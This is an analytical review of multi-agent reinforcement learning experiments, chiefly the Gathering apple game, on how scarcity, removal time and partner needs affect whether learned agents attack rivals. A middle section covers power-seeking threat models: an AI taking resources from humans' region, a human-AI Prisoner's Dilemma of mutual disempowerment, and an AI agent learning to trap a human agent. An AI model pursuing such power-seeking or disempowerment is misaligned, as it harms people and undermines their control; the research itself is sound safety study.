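# Environment Features Under Which Learned Agents Cooperate Rather Than Eliminate Rivals

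## The games, the agents and how aggression is measured

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. In many of these worlds, an agent can remove a rival from play, for a number of steps or permanently, and take the food the rival would have eaten. Nobody tells the agents to attack or to hold back. They start by acting at random and come to repeat whatever raised their own score. Whether they end up peaceful therefore depends heavily on features of the world, such as how quickly food grows back, what an agent loses by attacking, whether a task needs a partner, and whether the same agents keep meeting. Researchers can change one of these features, train the agents afresh and see how the amount of fighting changes. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, presented this kind of experiment as a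 way to understand, and perhaps control, complex systems such as economies and traffic.

### A world of apples and beams

Much of the evidence comes from small grid worlds. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a typical one, Gathering, in which two agents move about a flat grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. At every step, an agent picks one of eight actions: move forward, back, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. It sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so it can't see a rival behind it. Two hits from the beam take the rival out of the game for a set number of steps, the removal time. Leibo and colleagues call this number "conflict-cost", though the victim bears it. An episode lasts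 1,000 steps.

Hitting the rival earns nothing, and the victim loses no points. Firing uses a step the agent could have spent walking toward an apple, and the only possible gain is time alone with the apples. If hits scored points, agents would have a reason to fire in any environment, and the experiment could show little about how scarcity or partners affect aggression.

The beam has different effects in other games. In the commons game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), twelve agents share the apples and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty for anyone. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the time-out with a fine. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues,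 2022), a large suite of test worlds, includes a berry-planting game that uses both. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points from its score.

The basic design is still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into an orchard where each agent sees an 11-by-11 window. A hit sends the target back to a starting point and leaves it idle for 12 steps, but changes nobody's score. Beams that remove the target, fine it or do both give agents different reasons to fire, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

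### Markov games and independent learners

Each of these worlds is a Markov game. It has a set of states (where everyone stands, which apples are ripe, who is out of play), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward for each agent. The rewards need not sum to zero, so two agents can both do well. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

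Each agent tries to maximise its discounted return. For agent *i*, starting in state $s_0$ with everyone's policies fixed, this is

$$V_i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \gamma^3 r_{i,3} + \dots\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step *t*, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions at that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of a reward one step later. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default. An apple 25 steps away then counts for about 0.78 of an apple now; with a discount factor of 0.9 it would count for about 0.07. Firing a beam pays, if it pays at all, only through apples collected later in the rival's absence, so this one number bears directly on whether an agent has any reason to fire.

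The learning method in both 2017 studies is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, $Q_i(o,a)$, of the return it can expect if it takes action *a* on observing *o* and acts as well as it can afterwards. From each remembered experience it nudges the estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q_i(o,a) \leftarrow Q_i(o,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(o',a') - Q_i(o,a)\right]$$

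Here $o'$ is the next observation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. A small neural network (in Gathering, two hidden layers of 32 units) computes the estimates. The agent acts at random on every step at the start of training and on one step in ten by the end. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Since there are eight actions, an agent that never chose to fire would by then still fire at random on about one step in eighty, so a graph of its aggression during training would not fall to zero.

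An independent learner runs this procedure on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that classical reinforcement learning assumes the environment's rules stay fixed, an assumption that fails once other agents adapt. A habit that worked against a clumsy rival may stop working when the rival learns to aim. Leibo and colleagues accept this problem because they want to describe what a given learning rule produces, not to find the best rule. An independent learner can discover that fights go badly for it, but it doesn't reason about how its rival learns, so it cannot hold its fire in order to teach the rival to do the same.

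### Greed and fear

Game theorists had a much simpler model of such conflicts long before anyone trained agents on grids. In a matrix game two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe the outcome for one of them: R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when

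- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the victim;
- 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known case. Two suspects who both stay silent serve a year each. If one testifies and the other does not, the first goes free and the second serves three years; if both testify, both serve two. Each does better by testifying whatever the other does, and together they do worse. Leibo and colleagues set it beside Chicken and Stag Hunt, with these payoffs:

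| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns more whatever the other player does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. In Chicken, defection earns more only against a cooperator; against a defector, a player earns 1 by cooperating instead of 0. In Stag Hunt, a player facing a cooperator earns 4 by cooperating instead of 3, so the only reason to defect is the suspicion that the other player will.

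Here, "defect" means removing the rival and "cooperate" means leaving it in peace. When T is above R, removal is the better reply to a peaceful rival. When T is below R but P is above S, removal is the worse reply to a peaceful rival but the better reply to an attacker, so two agents that have learned to attack each other can keep fighting. Removal is strictly dominated only when both T is below R and P is below S, and the game is then no longer a social dilemma.

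### Estimating a payoff matrix by simulation

In a grid world, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than of a single action, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose long-run returns satisfy the inequalities above. They propose sorting policies into these sets by a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, with a lower and an upper threshold. Policies between the thresholds belong to neither set.

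They then estimate the four payoffs by a method known as empirical game-theoretic analysis. For Gathering it goes like this:

1. Train agents in many versions of the world, varying how fast apples return and how long a removed agent stays out.
2. Label the results. Policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removal times count as cooperative, those from worlds with scarce apples and long removal times as defecting.
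3. Fix the version of the world under study. Draw policies from the two sets and play them against each other for an episode: two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each.
4. Enter each agent's total reward in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeat until the averages settle.
5. Check the resulting R, P, S and T against the inequalities.

The resulting empirical payoff matrix reduces a thousand steps of play to a single choice between two policies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) warn in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that such a model typically covers only some of the strategies the simulator allows, and that its payoffs carry sampling error. "Dominant" in an empirical matrix therefore means dominant among the policies tested. Adding a peaceful policy that is better at dodging might change which policy is dominant.

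The labels in step 2 are also somewhat doubtful, because agents trained with plentiful resources may differ from agents trained with scarce ones in more than their aggression. For instance, if the agents trained with plentiful resources were rarely shot at, they may never have learned to evade a beam, which would lower S and make fear look larger than it otherwise would.

### More than two players

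With twelve players and two policies, there are 4,096 ways to assign the policies, and a payoff table becomes unwieldy, as Hughes and colleagues note. Their paper and one by Perolat and colleagues instead use the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It makes the simplifying assumption that a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate, not on which ones. The diagram for twelve players then needs only 24 numbers. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate, from none to all. One curve shows the remaining player's average return if it cooperates, and the other shows its average return if it defects. Researchers estimate each point as before, by simulating that mix of policies many times and averaging the returns.

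For any number of cooperating co-players, the higher of the diagram's two curves shows the better choice. The game has fear if the defection curve is higher at the left end, where few others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right end. If the defection curve is higher everywhere, defection is dominant, and the only equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing only their own choice) has everyone defecting. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many others cooperate. Perolat and colleagues add a third curve for the average over all players, and its peak marks the mix of cooperators and defectors that is best for the group.

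In a river-cleaning game from *OpenSocialJax*, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river. An agent that exploits four cooperators earns more than it would by joining them, so there is greed. But there is no fear, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns more than a defector does when everyone defects and no apples grow. The game therefore has the payoff pattern of Chicken, in which the curves for cooperating and defecting cross.

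The meaning of "defect" differs between diagrams. Perolat and colleagues compare a policy that tags rivals with one that does not, so their diagram is directly about removal. Hughes and colleagues made cooperators in their apple-harvesting game by preventing some agents from picking where apples were sparse. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained cooperators on a reward shared by all agents and defectors on their own reward alone. In *OpenSocialJax*, cooperators and defectors differ by a few sentences in each model's prompt about caring for the group or only for its own score. A defector in these last three studies may be greedy without ever attacking anyone. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) also notes that the standard definitions apply only to symmetrical games. They therefore do not cover a world in which only one agent has a beam.

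### What the measurements count

Researchers cannot tell from an agent's return how the agent earned it. Perolat and colleagues argue that in mixed-incentive games, no single number tracks the state of the group, and agents can grow steadily more skilled while everyone's returns fall. Researchers studying the removal of rivals therefore record behaviour as well as returns.

For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measure aggression by the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fires, including misses, divided by the time during which both agents are in play. A raw count would understate the aggression of an agent that aims well, because it spends much of the episode alone with nobody to fire at. In Wolfpack, a hunting game, a wolf cannot remove its partner, so they measure wolves per capture, the average number of wolves close enough to share the reward when one of them touches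 the prey. With two wolves, this average lies between 1 and 2. Their graphs show two minus the average, so 0 means the wolves always hunted together and 1 means they always hunted alone.

Perolat and colleagues added four measures for whole groups. Take *N* agents, an episode of *T* steps, and let $R_i$ be agent *i*'s total reward. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, $\sum_i R_i / T$, averaged over episodes. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

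$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls to 1/*N* when one of *N* agents takes everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a group that strips the trees early scores lower.

Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

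$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \text{agent-steps spent in time-out}\right]}{T}$$

Suppose twelve agents make 48 removals of 25 steps each in a 1,000-step episode. They lose 1,200 agent-steps in total, so peace is 10.8 out of 12. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) instead defines peace as a proportion of time steps, which would give 0.9 for the same episode. The four measures are still in use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies them to Gathering and to a river-cleaning game, with policies written by language models.

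Peace and the beam-use rate don't always change together. Doubling the removal time doubles the agent-steps lost to each hit, so peace drops even if agents fire no more often. Agents with poor aim can also fire constantly and still score well on peace. Neither metric measures whether the attackers benefited from attacking.

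## What an agent gains and loses by removing a rival

Whether an attack pays depends on what the attacker collects while its rival is away, less what the attack cost. A simple inequality keeps the relevant features of the world apart. It is an illustration, not a published theorem. Removal pays when

$$p\,(b-k)\,D > c + L$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *b* is the extra reward per step that the attacker collects because the rival is gone, and *k* is the reward per step that it loses because a partner is gone. On the right, *c* is the attacker's cost (time spent aiming, injury, exposure) and *L* is the expected loss from later retaliation. *D* is the removal time *T* with each step discounted:

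$$D = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^T = \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma}$$

Only the difference between *b* and *k* matters to the attacker. Competition for the same food raises *b*, while complementarity, where an agent earns more when another agent is present and active, raises *k*.

Suppose an agent collects two apples every twenty steps with a rival around and three once the rival is gone, so *b* is 0.05. The agent needs no partner and nobody retaliates, so *k* and *L* are 0. Each attack uses up four steps of foraging, so *c* is 0.4, and half of the attacks succeed.

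| Discount factor | Removal time | D | Expected gain | Cost | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 steps | 22.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 9.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.9 | 25 steps | 8.4 | 0.21 | 0.40 | No |

With a discount factor of 0.99, removing the rival becomes worthwhile if it stays away for at least 18 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, removal would not be worthwhile even if the rival never came back, because *D* cannot exceed 9 and the gain cannot exceed 0.225. Giving more weight to future rewards therefore makes this attack more attractive. The margin is small, though. If the rival learned to dodge and the success rate fell from 0.5 to 0.35, the gain in the top row would drop to 0.38 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

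Each feature of the environment enters through its own term:

| Feature of the world | Change in the balance |
|---|---|
| Abundant food | *b* falls toward 0 |
| Attacks that cost time, reward or injury | *c* rises |
| Attacks that often miss | *p* falls |
| Short removal time | *D* falls |
| Tasks that need a partner | *k* rises |
| Repeated meetings with agents that retaliate | *L* rises |

The discount factor affects both the gain and the loss, since retaliation also comes later. Giving more weight to future rewards encourages an agent to attack if no one retaliates, but can discourage it if someone does. With more agents, *b* is smaller for each survivor because they share the freed food. When one of two agents is removed, the other gets all of that food, but when one of twelve is removed, eleven share it.

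The inequality simplifies by treating *b* as constant throughout the rival's absence. More importantly, it takes the rival's behaviour as given. Removing a rival frees some apples, and if that rival shoots, removing it also reduces the time the attacker itself spends out of play.

### Dominated, conditional and unlearned

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) uses an economic model to specify exactly how the gain from attacking depends on the rival's behaviour. Two players each choose a hawkish action (attack) or a dovish one (peace). If both choose peace, each gets 0. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets *h*, called the player's hostility, and the opponent loses *d*. If both attack, each gets *h* − *m*. (The paper uses *c* for *m*, but *c* already has another meaning here.) Choosing attack over peace therefore adds *h* if the opponent is peaceful and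 *h* + *d* − *m* if the opponent attacks. These are, respectively, the greed and fear terms of the two-by-two games, and *h* corresponds to the left side of the reward balance minus the right when the rival is peaceful.

Leaving aside ties, attacking is dominant if an agent does better by attacking both when its rival attacks and when it doesn't, and strictly dominated if the agent does worse in both cases. An agent that does better by attacking only when its rival also attacks has the incentives of a player in Stag Hunt, and one that does better only when its rival doesn't attack has those of a player in Chicken.

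Peace weakly dominates attack if it never earns less than attack and sometimes earns more, whereas strict dominance requires it to always earn more. If an attack carries no penalty and frees no food, the attacker loses only whatever help its partner was giving. Such an attack is only weakly dominated, because removing an idle partner changes nothing. A trial-and-error learner that has met only idle partners has no experience that would teach it to stop attacking.

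If *b* is 0 and *c* is above 0, the left side of the balance is zero or negative and the right side is positive, whatever the removal time, discount factor or chance of success. Removal is therefore strictly dominated, provided that *b* is 0 against every rival. Very plentiful apples make *b* 0 only against rivals that leave the agent alone. A rival that fires can still put the agent out of play, and the agent then misses apples it could have collected, however many there are. Abundance removes the greed, but it may leave some fear unless attacks also do little harm or striking first fails to prevent them.

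A need for partners usually gives a weaker guarantee. If a helpful partner adds 0.08 per step in the top row of the worked example, *k* exceeds *b* and removing the partner has an expected effect of −0.33, even before subtracting the 0.4 that the agent loses by carrying out the removal. If the partner never helps, *k* is 0 and the gain returns to 0.55, which makes removal worthwhile. Needing partners therefore gives an agent reason to keep cooperative ones, but it may still do better by removing a useless or hostile one.

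That difference matters when agents are unsure of each other. Baliga and Sjöström describe a spiral in which a player who is almost hostile enough to attack regardless of what the opponent does cannot rule out that the opponent is a committed hawk, and so attacks in self-defence. Knowing this, slightly less hostile players attack too, and the same reasoning then spreads to players who are less hostile still. The possibility of committed doves can set off a similar spiral toward peace. Neither spiral changes the choice of a player for whom attacking is strictly dominated, since that player need not guess what the other will do.

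Some agents are peaceful because they never learned to fight. Leibo and colleagues trained Gathering agents with neural networks of two sizes and found that those with the larger network fired more. Their explanation is that hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, which an agent can do while mostly ignoring the other player. Both groups played under the same rules, so the restraint of the smaller-network agents is poor evidence that fighting was unprofitable. Fighting is also hard to discover. Removing a rival takes two hits, and an agent acting at random fires on two given successive steps only once in 64 tries, usually with nobody in the line of fire. Even if it succeeds, the reward comes gradually as extra apples rather than as a clear signal.

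Agents fired less, however, when they had a larger store of past experience to learn from. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helps agents evade the beam more than it helps them aim it. That would lower *p* in the balance, making the attack itself less profitable.

The empirical payoff matrix offers one way to tell whether agents stay peaceful because attacking is unprofitable or because they haven't learned to do it. It places aggressive policies trained elsewhere in the peaceful environment. If an aggressive policy earns more there than a peaceful one, the local agents missed an opportunity, at least by that measure. However, payoff tables built from total episode reward can mislead because they ignore discounting. In the worked example, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is right not to attack, given its own objective. A table of totals would still count removal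 as profitable, because without discounting the attack gains an expected 0.625 apples and loses 0.4. Training this agent for longer would not make it attack, since it has already learned its task correctly.

### When unrelated goals are enough for conflict

So far the two agents have wanted the same apples. AI safety researchers have asked more generally whether an agent would gain by taking other agents' resources or limiting their options even if its goals had nothing to do with them. The question comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any goal.

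Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a single agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent has a pool of resources, which it can spend in any region and which some actions replenish. It cares only about the final state, and its total utility is the sum of separate utilities for each region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where humans live, and can extract resources there without any permanent loss. If those resources would let it reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. A further theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region still takes the resources whenever they improve the outcome elsewhere by more than the most it could lose in that region.

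Their toy example has regions made of bits. The agent wants bits set to 1, and burning a bit releases one unit of energy, enough to flip another. If the agent is indifferent to a region of *m* bits and at least *m* bits elsewhere are still 0, it burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If it cares about the region, it still leaves at most one bit at 0 there and burns or flips the other 0s.

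Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems follow easily from the assumptions. Those assumptions settle most of the reward balance in favour of taking. Extra resources never hurt the agent, and the raid yields at least as much as it uses, so *c* is no obstacle. Only the end state counts, so nothing is discounted. Other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region, and one region can affect another only through the agent's resources, which leaves little room for retaliation. In this model the agent trades with others only as long as trade brings more than force, and whether it does is a question of fact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that force would bring more for a very powerful AI on Earth, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million more in biomass. Those figures are an estimate of *b*, while the claim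 that *c* and *L* would be small rests on the AI's assumed power.

An agent can gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power roughly as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, they all have complete power over the pizza at once. When agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is useful for most goals, and says the question deserves formal study. He finds that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless seeking it requires large sacrifices or they can expect to do very well without it. He thinks that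 in a world of many strong agents, where grabbing power is risky, the general usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what they do.

An exact result covers the opposite extreme, games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defined power for a single agent as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), extended the idea to several players by asking how well each could do, averaged over its possible goals, if it made the best reply to the others' current strategies. In fixed-total games, the players' powers add up to at least the total, and to exactly the total only at equilibrium. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, since either could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, that surplus disappears, and eventually one player's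 power can grow only if the other's shrinks. The theorem does not cover worlds where cooperation can increase the total reward.

Most of the grid worlds lie between these extremes, as does an experiment by Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) in *Instrumental convergence*. They put two agents in a 31-cell maze and gave each its own randomly drawn rewards for the cells, unrelated to the other's. They first trained one agent, standing for a human, then froze its policy and trained the second, standing for a powerful AI, against it. For every pair of positions, they calculated each agent's expected reward, averaged over many possible goals.

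Positions that were good for the human agent tended to be bad for the AI, even when the two could walk through each other. The correlation was −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.1 and −0.32 with 0.99. Harris and simonsdsuo then barred the agents from sharing a cell. At 0.1, the correlation weakened to −0.45 because both agents did better by keeping apart. At 0.99, it strengthened to −0.45, and the AI's best positions were now those from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9, though they report that threshold only as an informal observation. It fits the way *D* grows in the reward balance, since blocking takes time now and brings rewards later. However, the frozen human policy could not adapt or retaliate, so the experiment leaves out *L*.

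Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that, under present law, humans and AI systems are likely to face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even at great loss to itself. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property. Income from future contracts would then be a form of *k*, because whichever side destroyed the other would lose that income.

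An agent can also take away another's options without gaining anything from the loss. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes and was rewarded only for the user's influence over future states, measured by how much information the user's actions carried about those states. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander must lose influence if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains to the bystander elsewhere. This result nearly follows from its assumptions, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.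 They suggest that making attacks unprofitable may not protect a bystander whose losses are a side effect of some other profitable action. However, the user and the bystander both followed fixed policies, and a bystander that learned might have found ways around the boxes.

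## Abundant resources: the Gathering experiments

If food is so plentiful that a rival's harvest doesn't reduce an agent's own, the agent gains nothing by removing the rival. Leibo and colleagues tested this idea in Gathering, the two-player apple game, by varying the number of steps before a picked apple returns ($N_{\text{apple}}$) and the number of steps a tagged agent is out of the game ($N_{\text{tagged}}$). They trained pairs of deep Q-learners under many combinations of the two, for 40 million steps each (40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps), and measured how often the agents fired.

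Agents fired often where apples returned slowly and removal was long, and much less where apples returned quickly and removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose, so longer training might have led to somewhat more firing in the peaceful worlds. The results are less clear for mixed cases, such as scarce apples with short removal. Leibo and colleagues link aggression to scarcity combined with long removal in one passage, and to either condition in another.

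A longer removal time, or "conflict-cost", raises *D* in the reward balance without changing the attacker's cost, *c*, because the attacker has the apples to itself while its victim is gone. It also makes losing a fight worse, but an agent can't avoid that loss by not firing, since a peaceful agent loses just as much time when a rival hits it. The name "conflict-cost" is therefore misleading, because it makes it sound as if agents fought most where fighting harmed them most.

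Some of the apparent effect of removal time could come from how the beam-use rate is calculated. The rate is beam uses divided by the time both agents are in play, which long removals shorten. If the count includes shots fired while the rival is away, an agent that fires at random on one step in eighty has a rate of 0.0125 when its rival is never removed and 0.025 when its rival is away half the time. This problem has less effect on comparisons between scarce and plentiful apples at the same removal time.

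### Why most of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues also estimated a payoff matrix for each combination of the two numbers. Not every combination produced a social dilemma, but most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In those, an agent earned more reward by removing its rival, whether the rival was peaceful or aggressive.

The greed comes from the chance to collect all the apples alone. The fear arises because an agent does better fighting an aggressive rival than staying peaceful. Leibo and colleagues observed that two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none.

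An invented example shows the payoffs. Ten spots grow apples, and an agent needs two steps to reach and pick each apple, so it can pick at most 0.5 apples per step. If apples return after 20 steps, the field supplies 0.5 per step, which is enough for one agent but gives two agents only 0.25 each. If they return after 10 steps, the field supplies enough for both. Suppose an attacker keeps a peaceful rival out for 500 of the 1,000 steps, two attackers each lose 400 steps at different times, and attacking takes 60 steps away from foraging.

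| Apples collected in an episode | Apples return after 20 steps | Apples return after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both peaceful (R) | 250 | 500 |
| Attacker of a peaceful rival (T) | 360 | 470 |
| Both attack (P) | 235 | 270 |
| Peaceful victim (S) | 125 | 250 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the slower return and a Stag Hunt with the faster one. With the faster return, attacking a peaceful rival loses 30 apples, but attacking an aggressive one gains 20, because firing back shortens the agent's own time out of play. If firing back did not shorten that time, each attacker would also lose 500 steps, P would fall to 220, and attacking would be strictly dominated.

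### How much food is enough

Leibo and colleagues found that when apples were very abundant, even agents with high discount factors, which attacked more readily in other conditions, did not learn to attack. They attribute this to apples returning faster than a single agent could collect them. The extra reward *b* from collecting alone is then 0, so the discount factor no longer matters.

Strictly, *b* reaches 0 only when there is enough food for both agents at once. The table below shows the difference in the invented field, using the attack from the earlier worked example. That attack uses up four steps of foraging, succeeds half the time and removes the rival for 25 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

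| Apples return after | Apples per step, sharing | Apples per step, alone | Expected gain from attack | Cost of attack | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 | No |
| 12 steps | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.67 | No |
| 15 steps | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 20 steps | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 40 steps | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.50 | Yes |

When apples return after 15 steps, the field supplies 0.67 apples per step, more than a single agent can pick, yet an agent still gains by removing a peaceful rival. Peace doesn't require unlimited food, though. When apples return after 12 steps, the rival leaves the agent with fewer apples, but the loss is too small to justify an attack.

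An attacker also misses more apples while it aims when food is plentiful, whereas it loses little by attacking when food is scarce. Increasing the apple respawn time from 20 steps to 40 halves both the apples gained by removing a rival and the apples missed while aiming. Once one agent can eat everything the field supplies, further scarcity therefore doesn't change whether removing a rival is worthwhile.

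A short removal time can prevent attacks at any level of scarcity. In this example, attacking is never worthwhile if the removed agent returns within 8 steps. With a removal time of 10 steps, it is worthwhile only when apples take at least 19 steps to reappear. The example is therefore consistent with the view that aggression requires both scarcity and long removal.

How often agents fire also depends on the learner and its past experience. Leibo and colleagues found a gap in firing between larger and smaller networks at every level of scarcity they tried. In the commons game studied by Perolat and colleagues, tagging that began when food was scarce spread to periods when it was plentiful. Agents that have learned to fight may therefore not stop as soon as food becomes abundant.

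### Other learners and larger groups

Few later studies repeat the original test, and the name "Gathering" can be misleading. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), for example, uses it for the commons game, where apples grow back faster near other apples. Overharvesting can destroy the supply in that game, while in the original each apple returns on a fixed timer whatever the agents do. The nine environments in SocialJax, the newer suite by Guo and colleagues, include several versions of the commons game but not the original Gathering.

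The closest replication is in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018). It kept the two players and the two-hit beam, with apples returning after 40 frames and players after 20. It replaced Q-learning with independent actor-critic learning, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The defecting policies came from agents trained only on their own reward, and the cooperative ones from agents trained on their own reward plus half of the other player's. Blending the two produced policies that cooperated to intermediate degrees.

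An agent earned more by cooperating less, however much its partner cooperated, but the pair earned most when both cooperated. The Prisoner's Dilemma in Gathering therefore doesn't depend on Q-learning, or on taking cooperative policies from worlds with plentiful apples. But this experiment used only one return time and one removal time, so it can't show whether abundance leads to peace.

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform for simulating hundreds to millions of agents, rather than two. In one demonstration, agents have limited food and can kill one another. After training with a form of Q-learning, they first rushed to the food, but when two came close, they tried to kill each other. This supports the claim that scarcity produces fighting, though the demonstration includes no comparison with plentiful food.

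Such a comparison comes from Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, who adapted MAgent for a game called Survival. They kept the food at 160 items and changed the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Food items per agent | Survivors | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.70 | 227 | 1% |
| 630 | 0.25 | 490 | 22% |

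In the larger population, agents near the food rushed in to eat while those further away began killing. This fits the reward balance, since an agent unlikely to reach the food gives up little by fighting.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, for three reasons. A group attack earned a reward of 1, so some agents may have killed for that reward rather than for food. All the agents ran a single policy trained to raise the population's total reward, so they were not independent learners. Even the peaceful population had less than one item of food per agent and ate all of it, so abundance in the strict sense can't explain why its members left each other alone.

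*Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses a more recent version of Gathering, in which language models wrote the agents' policies as code. Ten agents shared about 120 apple sites. Eaten apples grew back after 25 steps, and agents removed by fire returned after 25 steps. The field could therefore supply at most about 4.8 apples per step. The best set of policies, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected an average of 4.59 per step, or about 96 percent of the maximum. Simple agents that never fired and always walked to the nearest apple collected only 1.29. Holding fire was not enough to use the food well, because the agents also had to stay out of each other's way.

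One of the successful programs assigned each agent the squares it could reach before anyone else and never used the beam. Another, written by a model given only the average reward of earlier attempts, divided the map into fixed strips, but its added rules for chasing and shooting rivals wasted actions.

A rough calculation suggests why fighting offered so little here. If the ten agents divide the full supply evenly, each gets 0.48 apples per step. Removing one gives each of the other nine about 0.05 more apples per step. Over a 25-step removal, the attacker gains less than 1.4 apples but loses 1.9 by giving up four steps of foraging. But a neighbour that could take over the victim's whole territory would gain far more, so the number of agents competing for the same patch matters more than the number on the map.

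The experiment cannot show whether a lone attacker would have prospered, because all ten agents ran the same code, and a change that made one aggressive made them all aggressive. It therefore compared the payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) and mutual defection (P), but never produced the payoff for defecting alone (T). An agent that learns from its own reward can discover the advantage of being the only attacker, which drives conflict in the original game.

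These studies, which cover different algorithms and group sizes, give good support to the claim that scarce food can lead learning agents to fight. But the claim that plentiful food keeps them peaceful still rests mainly on the original two-player experiment and on the argument that *b* falls to 0.

### Whether plenty lasts when populations grow

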